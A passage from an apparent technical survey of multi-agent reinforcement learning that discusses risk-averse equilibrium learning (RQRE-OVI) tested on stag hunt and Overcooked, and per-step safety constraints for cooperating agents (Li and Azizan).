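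With both methods, a defection in one state can lead to retaliation in others. Pepper's separate copies can't coordinate this kind of retaliation. But against a partner who defects whenever it can, this version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat would get 0 in two rounds out of five and 0.2 in the other three. Its average of 0.12 is below its maximin value, even though the partner, who averages 0.52, would also have done better by cooperating.

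### Caution with unfamiliar partners

Separate tables are no help when there are too many states to visit. The deep optimistic methods described earlier generalise between states, but they assume shared rewards. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, combine optimism about unfamiliar states with caution about the other players, whose rewards may differ. Their algorithm, RQRE-OVI, describes each state $x$ and joint action $a$ by a list of $d$ features, $\phi$, and estimates values by

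$$Q(x,a)=\min\left\{w^\top\phi+\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\;B\right\}.$$

The first term is a linear prediction with learned weights $w$. The second is a bonus scaled by $\beta$, where $\Lambda$ summarises the features seen so far. The bonus is large for combinations of features that have rarely come up, so the learner is optimistic about a state only if it has seen few similar states. The estimate has an upper limit of $B$.

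The caution comes in when the algorithm chooses actions. In one version, a player values a strategy by

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\tau u}\right],$$

where $u$ is its payoff and the average is over what the others may do. This is the risk-seeking formula of Zhang and colleagues with the sign reversed, so bad outcomes now get extra weight. The players also randomise a little, which, with enough caution, gives each state a single equilibrium that changes smoothly with the estimates. An ordinary Nash equilibrium can jump when an estimate changes slightly.

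Gonzales and colleagues use a stag hunt in which a player who takes the risk gets 4 if its partner does too and 0 otherwise, while a player who plays safe always gets 2. A player who cares only about its average payoff takes the risk if its partner is more than 50 percent likely to do so. With $\tau=1$, the threshold under the formula is 88 percent.

The algorithm has a proven bound on how much any player could gain, in risk-adjusted terms, by departing from the joint strategy. For the total gain over $K$ episodes, the bound's main term grows with $\sqrt{K}$ and depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. Errors in the risk and equilibrium calculations add a term proportional to $K$, so the bound on the average gain doesn't shrink to zero unless those errors do. The algorithm uses every player's rewards during training.

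In a grid version of the stag hunt, the less cautious agents learned to take the risk together and reached team returns near 60. The most cautious agents played safe and got about 20. Gonzales and colleagues then made one partner repeat a fixed action some of the time. The most cautious agents kept nearly all of their return, while the others lost much of theirs. These results are fractions of each agent's original return, so an agent that started at 60 could lose half and still get more than one that kept all of its 20.

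The results in Overcooked are better evidence for caution, because caution reduced performance only slightly in self-play. When the partner repeated a fixed action 30 percent of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60 to 80 percent of their return. The least cautious agents, and those that used Nash equilibria or had no risk aversion, kept less than 40 percent.

Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents that had trained with different algorithms and had never played together. The RQRE agents almost always earned at least as much as their partners, and moderately cautious ones earned two to three times as much as partners trained with Nash equilibria. However, this compares the two members of a pair, so it doesn't show how much a different agent would have earned with the same partner. Overcooked also rewards some intermediate steps, such as loading a pot, so part of the gap may reflect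 which agent did more of them.

RQRE-OVI builds a fixed amount of caution into its policy and has no fallback to switch to. As a result, it can give up cooperation with a willing partner, as in the stag hunt, and it doesn't become safer when a partner turns out to be hostile.

### Safety at every step

A guaranteed average payoff lets a learner make up for bad rounds later, which doesn't help when a single failure is unacceptable, such as a collision between two robots. M-Qubed's loss tolerance allows hundreds of failed attempts, so it has no equivalent in such settings. Many methods for safe multi-agent learning have a similar gap, because they limit only the expected total safety penalty over a whole run.

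*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) requires a constraint $h(x_t)\ge 0$ to hold at every step $t$. For a car approaching a wall, $h$ could be the number of free cells left. Suppose the car can reduce its speed by one cell per step before it moves. At a speed of 3, it moves two cells, then one, and then stops, so it needs three free cells. With only two, the constraint still holds, but the car can no longer avoid a crash.

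The agents therefore have to stay within a smaller set of states from which they can remain safe forever. Li and Azizan find this set with a safety value that looks at the worst moment of the future instead of adding up rewards:

$$V_h(x)=\gamma_h\min\{h(x),\,V_h(x')\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state under the agents' safety policies and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. A state is safe under those policies if its value is at least 0. The car with three free cells passes through 3, 1 and 0 and is safe, while the car with two passes through 2, 0 and -1 and isn't.

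Each agent learns two policies at the same time. The safety policy is trained only to raise the safety value. The task policy is trained to earn reward, but within the safe set it may choose only actions that keep the agents there, and outside the set it copies the safety policy. The safe set grows as the safety policy improves. Before every move, the agents check that the safety policy could still take over afterwards, whereas M-Qubed agents become careful only after losses.

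To keep the calculation manageable, the agents update one at a time. With five agents and ten actions each, one update compares 50 options per state instead of 100,000 joint actions. Li and Azizan prove that the process converges to a point where no agent can improve the result alone without breaking the shared constraint. But the agents may get stuck there when a better result requires two of them to change at once. For example, two robots carrying a beam may both need to turn left to avoid an obstacle. If only one turns, they drop the beam, so neither gains by turning alone. The same problem stops step-by-step improvement in the climbing game.

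The convergence proof covers games with a finite number of states. For larger problems, Li and Azizan use neural networks to approximate the safety value. They report much higher rewards and fewer violations than existing methods, but the strict constraint allows no violations at all.

Their agents also share a reward and train together. A learner that meets a stranger would need a set of states in which it can stay safe whatever the stranger does, and finding that set is again a maximin problem. The set can be much smaller than it is for agents that train together, or even empty. For example, if two cars drive towards each other in a single lane at a speed of 3, six free cells are enough when both brake, but no distance is enough if the other car never brakes and the learner can't leave the lane.
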